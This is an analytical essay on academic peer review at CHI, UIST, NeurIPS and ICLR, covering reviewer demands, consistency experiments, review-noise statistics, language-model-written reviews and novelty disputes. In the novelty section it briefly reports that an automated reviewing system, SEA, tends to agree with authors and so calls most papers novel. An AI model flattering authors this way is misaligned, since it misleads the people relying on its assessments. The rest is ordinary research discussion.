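HCI researchers have complained about excessive reviewer demands for nearly two decades, but the early complaints were about user studies. According to the summary that UIST gives its authors, Dan Olsen argued in 2007 that usability tests alone can't evaluate a complex system, and that reviewers shouldn't hunt for fatal flaws or dwell on what a system doesn't do. Olsen proposed other criteria, such as how much effort a system saves designers and whether it scales to larger problems. A year later, Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton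 argued that usability evaluation suits well-known tasks but may reveal little about an early invention that could change what people do. In 2009, James Landay complained that reviewers were asking for "2-4 years more work", because authors had to rebuild commercial systems just to run a controlled comparison.

Both conferences now side with these critics in their rules. UIST tells authors that user tests are "not strictly required", as long as the paper supports its claims with evidence. CHI 2027's *Contributions to CHI* allows a systems paper without a user study if it has another appropriate form of validation. Yet the interviewees describe reviewers who want both a user study and a technical evaluation, so reviewers seem to have added the newer demand for technical evaluation to the older one for user studies.

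### What CHI and UIST changed

The recent rule changes mainly respond to the growing number of submissions. CHI received 6,730 complete submissions for 2026, up from 5,014 a year earlier (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, 2025, *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes*). The CHI 2026 chairs (2025) feared that overloaded reviewers would write superficial reviews, or that the conference would run out of qualified people.

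A desk rejection turns a paper away before outside reviewers see it, traditionally for a simple fault such as using the wrong template. In an assisted desk rejection, two associate chairs, the committee members who handle the paper, read it more closely. They can propose rejection if the literature review, the description of methods or the data are "grossly insufficient", or if the contribution is much too small for the paper's length. More senior chairs have to agree.

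Two of these four grounds concern evidence, but CHI seldom used them. *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections*, by Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, breaks down the reasons by subcommittee, and its figures add up to 492 assisted rejections. CHI rejected 235 papers for failing to engage with earlier research and 179 for making too small a contribution, but only 60 over their methods and 18 for too little data. Each paper has one recorded reason, so some of the 235 may have had poor data too. Even so, the new step mostly removes papers that have little connection to HCI research or add little to it, and leaves reviewers to judge the evidence.

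The reasons also varied widely between subcommittees. The subcommittee for qualitative studies of people cited a small contribution in 30 of its 35 assisted rejections, while the one for quantitative studies cited missing context in 22 of 27. The submissions may have differed that much, or the two subcommittees may have had different ideas of what makes a paper hopeless.

UIST adopted the same four grounds for 2026 but used them less often, rejecting 57 of 1,259 submissions this way, according to UIST 2026's *Announcements*. CSCW 2026 also added an assisted rejection phase. UIST brought back a page limit as well, of ten pages for a standard paper. Appendices don't count toward the limit, but readers must be able to follow the paper without them, and relying on them heavily can get a paper rejected. This is difficult for authors because reviewers want more detail about the model, and authors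 have been putting that detail in the appendix.

The two conferences give authors very different chances to respond to reviews.

| | CHI 2026 | UIST 2026 | CHI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who assess a fully reviewed paper | Two associate chairs, two outside reviewers | Two associate chairs, two outside reviewers | One associate chair, at least three outside reviewers |
| What authors can send | Revised paper and a reply | Reply of up to 5,000 characters | Revised paper and a reply |
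| Time allowed | About a month | About a week | Four weeks |
| Who gets the chance | Papers that at least one associate chair thinks worth revising | All authors | Papers with mostly positive outside reviews |

Mayer and Freeman report in *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* that CHI invited 39% of its 2026 submissions to revise and accepted about a quarter of all submissions. Like the NeurIPS rebuttal, the revision period leaves time for new model runs but seldom for a new study with people. CHI rejects a paper if reviewers think the authors can't make the necessary changes in time. A reviewer who wants to give a borderline paper a chance may therefore ask for a technical evaluation even when a better user study would be more useful.

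For 2027, CHI is trying to tie its demands more closely to each paper's claims. The CHI 2027 *Papers Review Process* introduces an automated tool that assesses whether a paper's evidence, argument or design work supports its claims, whatever its method. If the tool suggests an early rejection, an associate chair reads and judges the paper, and two senior chairs must confirm that judgment. In its *Guide to Reviewing Papers*, CHI also asks reviewers to evaluate each paper by its own aims and methodology.

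The chairs have also redesigned how they match papers with reviewers. *Finding the Right Reviewers* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old keywords were often too broad to help. Authors had attached "Qualitative Methods" to 23.6% of submissions in 2026, and some reviewers had marked themselves as experts in everything. The new descriptors cover a paper's method, including its assumptions about what counts as knowledge, as well as its topic, so that an interpretive study is less likely to go to someone who only runs experiments.

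Better matching of reviewers to papers should reduce misplaced demands, but it could also protect papers from fair ones. If every reviewer shares the authors' assumptions, nobody may ask how often the model fails. Cox and colleagues want each paper's reviewers to cover its topic, method and contribution between them, which leaves room for a mixed group. For a system whose claims depend on a language model, the senior participant's combination of HCI specialists and briefed outsiders seems safer. CHI will probably get the outsiders anyway, because in 2027 each team of authors must provide four reviews, so more submissions from machine learning researchers will mean more reviews from them.

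### Better evidence or a longer list of sections

One assistant professor in the interviews thought that many overloaded reviewers now check for a "laundry list" of sections instead of asking whether a paper's methods suit its claims. The list includes a formative study (which explores users' needs before the design), a technical evaluation and a comparative usability study. Another participant called the pressure to include a formative study "ridiculous", since their own design decisions came from personal experience.

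Dix (2026) defends standard formats in *Not at CHI*, which accompanied a CHI panel on reporting standards. Dix, an HCI researcher who has published for 40 years, argues that they would make reviews more consistent and help newcomers who haven't learned how CHI authors write. Researchers who know what they will have to report can also plan better studies. Dix would let authors depart from the format, because a rigid one would keep the field from changing, but they would have to justify doing so and meet a higher standard. These demands may be enough to make cautious authors keep to the standard format.

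Felix Navarro and colleagues tie the amount of evidence a paper needs to its claim, rather than providing a checklist. They compare two published systems. Rehearsal uses a language model to play the other person in a conflict so novices can practice resolving it. If the simulation is unrealistic or the feedback is poor, the claim that people learn from it is doubtful, so the paper needed a technical evaluation and included one. Textoshop lets people edit text with tools modeled on the image editor Photoshop, treating words somewhat like pixels. Its contribution is the design, and the paper doesn't claim that the model is robust, so a technical evaluation would have added little.

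By this rule, reviewers are right to ask for technical evaluations of most oversight tools. A tool that warns people about a chatbot's errors is useful only if enough of its warnings are correct, and a user study of a few dozen outputs can't establish that. A technical evaluation would only make a paper like Textoshop longer.

How authors carry out the extra test also matters a great deal. Some participants had added theirs after the user study, often because reviewers asked. By then the authors may have changed a prompt, or the company behind the model may have updated the model, so the test and the user study would cover different systems. Authors also tend to build their own test sets, and by then they know where the model does well. Reviewers can address much of this by asking which version of the system each study used and whether the authors finalized the test inputs before seeing the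 outputs.

Technical evaluations can also be expensive. One participant had to run a technical comparison costing about $20,000 to get a paper accepted. The same money would pay about $28 to each of the 706 people in the previous section's example, a study large enough to detect a ten-point improvement in how often people catch errors. Another participant, whose paper reviewers had rejected, asked, "Why not just do a better job at the user study?" If a paper claims that people catch more errors with a tool, the user study is often the better use of the money. A technical evaluation can establish that the tool's warnings are accurate, but the authors still need a user study to find out whether anyone acts on them.

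## How often reviewers agree about the same paper

A paper normally gets one set of reviewers, so its authors can't know what another set would have decided. A conference can measure how often decisions agree by sending the same papers to two separate committees. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, and these are still the only direct measurements at a machine learning conference. Both are now dated because the conference has grown, from 1,678 submissions in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021 and more than twice that in 2025. More recent estimates come from statistical models of public review scores.

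### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014, the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups and divided the area chairs by hand so that each group covered the same range of expertise. Each group assigned at least three reviewers to each of these papers, and the authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each group. The conference accepted any paper that either group wanted to accept. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

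| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and two committees that reject three papers in four will often reject the same ones by chance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 rejected 21 of them (49%). Committee 2 accepted 44, and committee 1 rejected 22 of them (50%).

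Soon after the conference, the computer scientist Eric Price estimated this share at 57% in a blog post. He knew the number of split decisions but not the full table, so he assumed that each committee had met its target of accepting 22.5% of papers. That would be 37 or 38 papers, and 21 out of 37 is 57%. The committees accepted more papers than that, so half is the better figure. It is still imprecise, because it depends on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted somewhere between 38% and 64% of the first committee's choices.

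The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They again duplicated a tenth of the submissions, and 882 of these duplicated papers were still under review when authors received their first reviews. This time they randomly split the reviewers and area chairs separately for each paper. They also kept the experiment secret from the committees, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

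Random selection provides a baseline for judging the results. If two committees each accepted a share *p* of the papers at random, they would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of all the papers, and each would reject a share 1 − *p* of those the other accepted.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
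| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35% |
| Acceptances the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |
| Rejections the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

In both years, the committees' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The conference grew more than fivefold between those years, but consistency did not visibly change.

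NeurIPS also selects some accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. When one committee highlighted a paper, the other rejected it outright 48% of the time, about as often as for ordinary acceptances (51%).

The committees agreed even less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. NeurIPS sends a paper to its ethics reviewers only if someone flags it, so whether an expert looks at how researchers treated their human participants may depend largely on who reviews the paper.

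### Why two committees reach different decisions

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and the committees didn't really disagree. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. If borderline calls count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

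Other splits are more worrying. In their blog post *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the chairs describe cases in which one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a methodological flaw, an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Some simple arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose one reviewer in five would notice that the user study of the highlighting tool, the example from earlier sections, has no comparison group. A panel of three then has a 49% chance of including such a reviewer:

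$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

If two such panels review the paper, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will notice the problem. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the result would be similar for any skill that a sizable minority of reviewers have.

The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Authors knew they had two chances, and some put most of their effort into the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This would tend to make the two decisions differ, but 50 of 882 papers can't account for most of the 203 splits.

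### Measuring noise from public scores

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, and NeurIPS hasn't published another such experiment since 2021. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, November 2026) instead estimates agreement from the first-round scores that ICLR publishes, covering ICLR 2023 to ICLR 2027.

Review noise, *n*, is the variance among reviews of one paper divided by the variance between papers. The model behind this measure assumes that every paper has a quality and that each reviewer perceives that quality plus a random error. If *n* is 1, the errors vary as much as the papers' quality does. If *n* is 4, the errors have four times the variance of the papers' quality, so a single score depends much more on the reviewer than on the paper.

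Two readings of the same paper share its quality but not their errors, so the correlation between them is

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Averaging *k* reviews divides the variance of the error by *k*. The reliability of the average, meaning its correlation with the average from a second panel of the same size, is therefore

$$\frac{k}{k+n}$$

In 2023 the estimated noise was 2.73, so two readings of one paper had a correlation of 0.27. By 2027 the noise had risen to 4.21 and the correlation had fallen to 0.19. Papers had an average of 3.75 reviews in 2023 and 3.09 in the 2027 data, which gives

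$$\text{2023: } \frac{3.75}{3.75+2.73} \approx 0.58 \qquad\qquad \text{2027: } \frac{3.09}{3.09+4.21} \approx 0.42$$

ICLR 2027 would need almost six reviews per paper to match the reliability of 2023, and about 38 to reach a reliability of 0.9. These formulas slightly overestimate the reliability of the real process, because reviewers have to round their opinions to a few fixed scores.

The NeurIPS experiments offer a check on these numbers. In 2021, the two committees' average first-round scores had a correlation of 0.575. Under the reliability formula, this implies noise of 2.2 if each committee had three reviewers per paper and 3.0 if it had four. The ICLR estimate for 2023 falls within that range. The 2014 correlation of 0.55 implies noise of about 2.5 with three reviewers.

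That is well above what Cortes and Lawrence inferred from the 2014 scores. After adjusting for how harsh each reviewer usually was, they attributed half the variation to opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share, which corresponds to a noise of about 1. But with that much noise, the average scores from two panels of three reviewers would have a correlation of 0.75, not 0.55, so their model probably understates how much committees differ.

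### What the noise does to the list of accepted papers

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference for each year to see how these levels of noise affect authors. They assigned each imaginary paper a quality, generated scores using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews, and accepted the 32% of papers with the highest averages. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if its quality is in the top 32%. They also reran each conference with new reviewers.

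| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Review noise | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted again in a rerun | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

In the 2027 simulation, 58.5% of the accepted papers deserve acceptance, and a rerun accepts only 47% of the originally accepted papers. Choosing papers at random would give 32% for both. A paper in the top tenth has a one-in-four chance of rejection, and 22% of the accepted papers come from the bottom half. Review still favors better papers, since the median accepted paper is better than 75% of the pool and the median rejected paper is better than only 38%. Review is least accurate near the cutoff, where a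 paper that just deserves acceptance has a 41% chance of getting in.

The share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Having fewer reviews per paper accounts for about three points of that drop, and the rise in noise accounts for only 0.7. The rest came from a new rating scale with four levels instead of six, which leaves many papers tied. In the simulation, 21% of papers have an average score exactly at the cutoff, and the model selects among them at random.

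These figures all come from a simulation, and ICLR hasn't announced its 2027 decisions yet. The simulated conference accepts papers on first-round average scores alone, while a real area chair reads the reviews and the authors' reply. For 2024 and 2025, three quarters of the papers with the highest first-round averages got in, so the simplification is reasonable but far from exact.

"Quality" in the model means only what reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common, including any shared prejudice. If nearly every reviewer prefers a benchmark to a user study, a benchmark paper counts as better in the model. The simulation therefore shows how consistently reviewers would pick the same papers, not whether those papers are sound.

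The data for 2027 are also an early snapshot, taken on November 6, the day after authors received their reviews. More reviews may have arrived since, which would make the real process more reliable than the simulated one. The snapshot omits papers already withdrawn by then, but this matters little, because a separate archive that includes some of them gives a noise of 4.14 instead of 4.21. The evidence for a rise between 2023 and 2025 is stronger, because those scores come from the release of the reviews and use the same scale.

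### Why noise rose when reviewers were no more scattered

Review scores became noisier between 2023 and 2025 because the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviews of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. As papers' scores moved closer together, the same amount of disagreement changed their order more often. Reviewers did not disagree more about the same paper, so carelessness or overwork does not seem to explain the added noise.

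The share of ratings that were an 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share of low scores barely changed. By 2025, six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. The noise between two reviewers who rated themselves as confident also rose, from 2.7 to 3.9, almost as high as it had been between less confident reviewers in 2023.

Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell why high scores became rarer. As the conference grew, it may have attracted mostly middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to call anything a clear accept. If papers have become more alike, accepting the wrong one does less harm than it used to, because it is nearly as good as the one it displaced. If reviewers have instead stopped distinguishing excellent papers from decent ones, each wrong acceptance does as much harm as before, and wrong acceptances are more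 common.

Final scores, which reviewers can change after reading the rebuttal and each other's reviews, don't show the same rise. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the noise in final ICLR scores stayed between about 1.1 and 1.7 from 2018 to 2025, with no trend. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) applied a similar model to final scores from 2017 to 2025 and also found no robust trend. In Huang's simulations, two committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, about as often as the real committees at NeurIPS.

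Final scores probably make reviewing look more consistent than it is, because reviewers of the same paper move closer together during the discussion, and this can't be separated from independent agreement in a model. Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted that committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers, but they had disagreed on 26.6%. The correlation between the two NeurIPS committees' average scores was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it, so agreement reached within one committee hardly carried over to the other. First-round scores are a better guide to what new reviewers would think, though they leave out anything reviewers learn from the authors.

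Adding reviewers would help only a little. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that ICLR 2027 would need about 33,000 more reviews to return to 2026's average of 3.9 per paper. At three hours per review, that is about 50 working years. In the simulation, the added reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belong from 58.5% to 60.8%.

They favor a process in which authors first rank short summaries of each other's papers, and only the leading papers get full reviews. In their simulation, this picks better papers in about half the reviewing time. The result depends on the untested assumption that someone reading a summary judges about as well as someone reading the paper. That seems doubtful for studies with people, since a summary will rarely mention how researchers recruited participants or what they compared the system with.

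### Machine-written reviews

Some reviewers now have a language model write part or all of their review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the study found that fully generated reviews give ratings in a narrow range and fail to distinguish good papers from bad ones. Such reviews could be one reason scores have moved closer together, but nobody has tested this.

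In 2026, ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR explains in its retrospective that it ran two detection programs on every review and told area chairs which reviews both programs had flagged as entirely machine-written. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review. ICLR didn't discard flagged reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may have used a model only to polish the writing.

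NeurIPS set up the *AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* for its 2026 main track. Each participating reviewer worked without a language model on some papers and could consult one on others, either freely or with structured guidance. The condition for each paper was chosen at random. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published the results yet. Its evaluations and datasets track did not take part, and that track's reviewing guidelines banned all use of language models and AI agents.

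*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an ICML experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers and papers either to a complete ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. But in a survey afterward, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it didn't allow. The experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing a ban, which may be quite different from the effect of a ban that reviewers obeyed.

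AI reviews may eventually be better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They studied journal reviews, so the result is weak evidence about conference acceptance. If a conference gave every paper a review from the same model, its committees would probably agree more often, but they would also share that model's blind spots.

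### Whether higher scores pick out better papers

Committees can agree on a decision and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Similarly, committees won't disagree about whether a user study had enough participants if no reviewer ever asks.

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether the 2014 scores predicted how many citations the papers had seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

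Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but poor at recognizing strong ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and when scores vary little, their correlation with anything else tends to shrink. The near-zero correlation suggests that differences in score among accepted papers mean very little, but it doesn't prove that reviewers can't recognize a strong paper.

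For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations (with a correlation of 0.25) better than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

Citations measure influence, and an influential paper may not be rigorous. A paper on a popular oversight tool may be cited hundreds of times even if its user study had 12 participants and no comparison group. No similar study seems to have checked whether review scores predict which results about people will replicate.

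### Acceptance by subject area

These estimates cover papers from all subjects together, but acceptance rates differ by subject. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic. ICLR accepted 30.4% of them overall, but among the 146 topics with enough papers, the rate ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

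Acceptance rates also differed between topics for papers with the same score. Of the papers averaging about 5.0, ICLR accepted 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. Comparing extremes exaggerates the difference, and the typical gap between two topics at that score in 2026 was about six percentage points. Area chairs may have had good reasons for these differences, such as knowing that reviewers in some fields score more harshly. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether they did, because ICLR doesn't record how area chairs interpret scores.

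There seem to be no published figures on reviewer agreement or acceptance for human-AI interaction, alignment or safety papers. The closest topics in Xu and colleagues' data are about models more than people.

| Topic at ICLR | Submissions, 2025 | Accepted, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models as judges | 72 | 41.7% | 230 | 29.1% |
| Reducing hallucinations | 39 | 41.0% | 108 | 28.7% |
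| All papers | | 32.2% | | 28.5% |

Both topics were small in 2025 and did well that year, but were close to average in 2026. ICLR's area label for societal questions and fairness, used only in 2024, had one of the largest disadvantages of any area. Xu and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect the label's vague definition. These figures don't separate papers that tested people from papers that didn't.

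Applying the noise estimates to human-AI interaction research therefore means inferring from the whole pool of papers. Xu and colleagues found that reviewer disagreement also varies with a paper's topic, though topic explained only a small part of the variation. Reviews of papers about people could well be noisier than average at ML venues, because some reviewers know how to judge a user study and many don't. But reviewers might agree more than usual if most of them ignore the study and judge only the model.

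Researchers could measure how noisy review scores are for papers that make claims about people, because the method that Arbuzov and colleagues use needs only public scores. They would first have to identify those papers, and they would need several years of them, since a single year of a small field could look much more or less noisy than the rest of the conference by chance. The margin of error on the noise estimate was about 0.25 either way with the 4,833 papers of 2023, and it would be around five times as large with 200 papers.

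## Disputes over whether a paper is new

Reviewers can find nothing else wrong with a study and still recommend rejecting it for lack of novelty, because they think someone has already done it. This is a particular problem for research on people, where the most useful next study is often a larger test of an existing tool.

NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 guidelines that a paper without a new method can still be original if it gives new insights into existing ones, and calls such work "equally valuable". But it has stricter requirements for two of the contribution types authors can choose. A "Concept and Feasibility" paper, whose idea is too broad to validate fully in one paper, must contain highly novel ideas. A "Negative Results" paper must contradict something that people widely believe. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

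Suppose a published study found that the highlighting tool from earlier sections helps readers catch a chatbot's errors. A second team repeats the study with new participants and gets the same result. NeurIPS has no contribution type for replications, so the team would probably submit a general paper and argue that it deepens understanding of the tool. A reviewer could object that researchers already knew the result. A team that ran the first careful user study of a popular tool would have a better case, because its findings would be new even though the tool wasn't.

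If the second team instead found that the tool didn't help, the published study would make that negative result surprising. Without the published study, a reviewer could say that nobody had much reason to expect the tool to work, and so judge the same data less original.

NeurIPS (2026) gives authors two examples of negative results: a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a paper that uses experiments and theory to show that standard accounts of why neural networks generalize are inadequate. Neither paper tested people. NeurIPS places another paper with negative findings, on AI in health care, in the evaluations and datasets track because it is mainly about evaluation. A null result from a user study might also fit better in that track.

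NeurIPS also expects more from a negative result than an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped. This is reasonable for studies with people. In the earlier sample-size example, a study with 20 people per group would usually find no effect whether or not the tool worked, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the tool didn't work. With 353 people per group, a null result would be fairly good evidence against a ten-point improvement.

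Requiring results to be surprising is harder to defend. If a large study shows that a widely used warning label has no effect, people who rely on the label need to know, even if many researchers already suspected it.

Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) instead judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The method doesn't have to be new. A sound replication of the highlighting study could qualify if people who build such tools would want to know the result. A reviewer could still dismiss it as uninteresting, but would find it harder to argue that no reader would care than that the result isn't new.

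### What a novelty dispute consists of

A novelty dispute has four parts: the authors' claim, the earlier work a reviewer cites against it, the overlap between the two, and the authors' answer. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) extracted 197 such disputes from ICLR reviews, each pairing a submission with an earlier paper cited against it. Their extraction instructions distinguish duplicates, substantial overlap and incremental work. The table applies these categories to the highlighting tool, with invented objections and answers.

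| Overlap | Reviewer's objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | An earlier paper presents the same tool and tests it in the same way | Point out a difference the reviewer missed, or present the study as a replication |
| Substantial overlap | An earlier tool highlights doubtful sentences in medical summaries | Compare the two tools, or explain why results from doctors may not hold for other readers |
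| Incremental | The tool only adds color coding to a known method | Show that the small change greatly increases the number of errors people catch |

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether it shares the submission's research problem, method or findings. A first user study of a known tool shares a method with earlier work but has new findings, so a reviewer who looks only at the method will mistake it for a repeat. A successful replication deliberately shares all three with the original study, so it is more open to the objection that it isn't new than almost any other kind of paper.

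Many disputes concern only one of a paper's claims. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, collected 160 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023 in which a reviewer said that earlier work had already established a contribution. ICLR accepted 62 of them (39%) and rejected 96. Its acceptance rate for all papers between 2021 and 2026 was about 30%. The sample wasn't random, so disputes may still hurt a paper's chances, but they don't rule out acceptance. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge novelty claim by claim, because even highly original papers usually contain some contributions that aren't new.

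### How reviewers argue about novelty

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), Afzal, Nakov and colleagues studied 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers discussed novelty at length. A language model picked out sentences about novelty, an annotator checked them, and the lead researcher read them for recurring patterns.

Reviewers often checked a paper's account of earlier work. They looked for missing comparisons and tried to separate new ideas from better implementations of old ones. They differed in whether they judged the paper as a whole or each contribution separately, and in whether they looked for a new method or considered the entire system. They adjusted their expectations to how mature the research area was. These reviewers were probably more thorough than most, because the researchers who studied their reviews chose papers with a lot of discussion of novelty.

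Reviewers still often disagreed about whether a paper was new. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed on its novelty 62.8% of the time, according to the language model that compared their conclusions. On one paper, half the reviewers considered the method and the others considered the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. On a paper about protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognized earlier work on the same techniques, while others thought the techniques were new. In about a fifth of the comparisons, the reviewer didn't engage with any earlier work.

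Human-AI interaction papers at ML venues are likely to face two kinds of mistaken judgment about novelty. A reviewer who knows machine learning but not HCI may credit a paper with discovering something about warnings that HCI researchers established years ago. The same reviewer may call a new finding about people unoriginal because the paper used a standard model.

A judgment of novelty can also be hard to tell from a general opinion of the paper. Liu and Zhai found that they couldn't separate ICLR reviewers' novelty scores from the reviewers' views of a paper's quality. If a reviewer calls a paper unoriginal mainly because they found it weak, a careful comparison with earlier work won't change their mind.

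Authors and reviewers don't always emphasize the same kind of novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared introductions with reviews for 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, a natural sciences journal. Authors promoted new results in 87% of papers, new theory in 38% and new methods in 30%. Of the reviewers' sentences about a particular kind of novelty, 50% concerned results, 28% methods and 22% theory. The first set of percentages counts papers and the second counts sentences, so they show only roughly that reviewers spread their attention more evenly. In reviews of the 140 papers on the scientific community and society, about 71% of these sentences concerned methods. If ML reviewers also focus on methods, they may undervalue a study that uses an ordinary method to learn something new about people.

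Yang and Zhang also measured how strongly authors promoted their work with words such as "unique" and "revolutionary". Stronger promotion correlated with better novelty assessments only for the most novel third of papers, judged by how unusual their combinations of references were. For moderately novel papers, it correlated with more disagreement among reviewers. The effects were tiny, since promotion and all the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 1% of the variation in assessments. The study included only papers the journal had accepted, so the results can't show whether overselling gets papers rejected.

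### Why it is easier to call a paper new

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) checked reviewers' statements about novelty against earlier research. The reviews covered 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and were written by people and by five automated reviewing systems. A language model extracted each statement, software searched for related papers published no later than the year of submission, and the model rated how well those papers supported the statement.

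The literature gave more support to claims that a paper was novel than to claims that it wasn't, whether people or automated systems made them. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues attribute this to how the claims were checked. A reviewer's claim that a paper isn't novel gets full support only if the search finds a specific earlier paper that did the same thing, whereas a claim that it is novel gets support whenever the search finds nothing close.

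A poor search for earlier work makes papers look newer than they are. The search in *PRISM* found only 34% of the earlier papers that reviewers had cited. If 50 out of 100 submissions repeat earlier work, a search that finds the earlier paper 34% of the time will catch 17 of the repeats and miss 33. A reviewer who calls all 100 submissions novel will then appear to be right about 83 of them, although only 50 are new.

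One of the automated systems, SEA, benefited from this. 83% of its statements described the work as novel, compared with 62% of human reviewers' statements, and it received the best novelty score. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues attribute the higher percentage to SEA's tendency to agree with authors.

The scores are unreliable. In an audit, researchers found that only 42% of the extracted statements were claims about novelty, and that the search had found enough evidence to judge only 17% of claims. The ranking of reviewers by novelty score also changed when the researchers removed the wrongly extracted statements. But the asymmetry doesn't depend on the exact scores, because any check that treats a search that finds nothing as support will have it.

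A reviewer who has read little of the relevant research will sincerely think a paper is new, and nothing in the review will show that this is a mistake. A reviewer who thinks a paper isn't new should name the earlier work and say which claim it undermines, because otherwise authors can't answer the objection and an area chair can't check it. A vague objection may still be correct, since people sometimes remember a result but not where they read it.

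### Asking a language model

A conference could use a language model to settle these disputes. Afzal and colleagues built a system that retrieves related papers and compares them with a submission. Its conclusions matched those of human reviewers 75.3% of the time, while reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. But the test favored the system, because the researchers based its instructions on the same 182 papers they tested it on. They also used one model, GPT-4.1, to run the system, rewrite the human assessments in a common style, and judge whether the two agreed. Agreement depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, rising from 24.7% with a simple prompt to 71.5% with the researchers' detailed prompt alone.

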